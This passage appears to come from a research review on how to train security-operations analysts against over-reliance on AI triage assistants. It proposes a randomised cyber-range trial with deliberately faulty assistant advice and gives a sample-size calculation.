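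*Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a similar exercise for military officers, who would have to lead while information was disrupted, distorted or shaped by an adversary. The paper does not report a trial, and the exercise does not use a cyber range. Simulated phishing has had disappointing results, which is a reason to measure whether a realistic exercise changes later behaviour rather than assume that it will.

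None of the experiments described here trained cyber analysts with wrong or missing advice and tested them later. Two proposed studies would help explain how analysts use advice, but would not test this training either. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a 40-person study of whether better signals about an assistant's reliability improve decisions. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure while varying the assistant's explanations, sources and stated confidence.

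Researchers could test failure exposure by randomly assigning analysts to one of two courses in a cyber range. Both groups would use the same assistant for the same amount of time and receive the same explanation of how people over-rely on advice. In one course, the assistant would always work properly. In the other, it would sometimes mark attacks as safe, flag harmless activity or crash, and the trainers would explain each failure afterwards.

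Three months later, both groups would work several shifts with an updated assistant that gave mostly correct advice but made new errors. In Bono's trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the assistant wrongly cleared. If training halved that share to 23%, researchers would need about 65 analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, assuming each analyst saw one such attack.

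The researchers would also have to count how many correctly closed alerts each group reopened, how many innocent users lost access, and how many alerts were still waiting at the end of each shift. A final shift without the assistant would show whether the analysts could still investigate alerts themselves.
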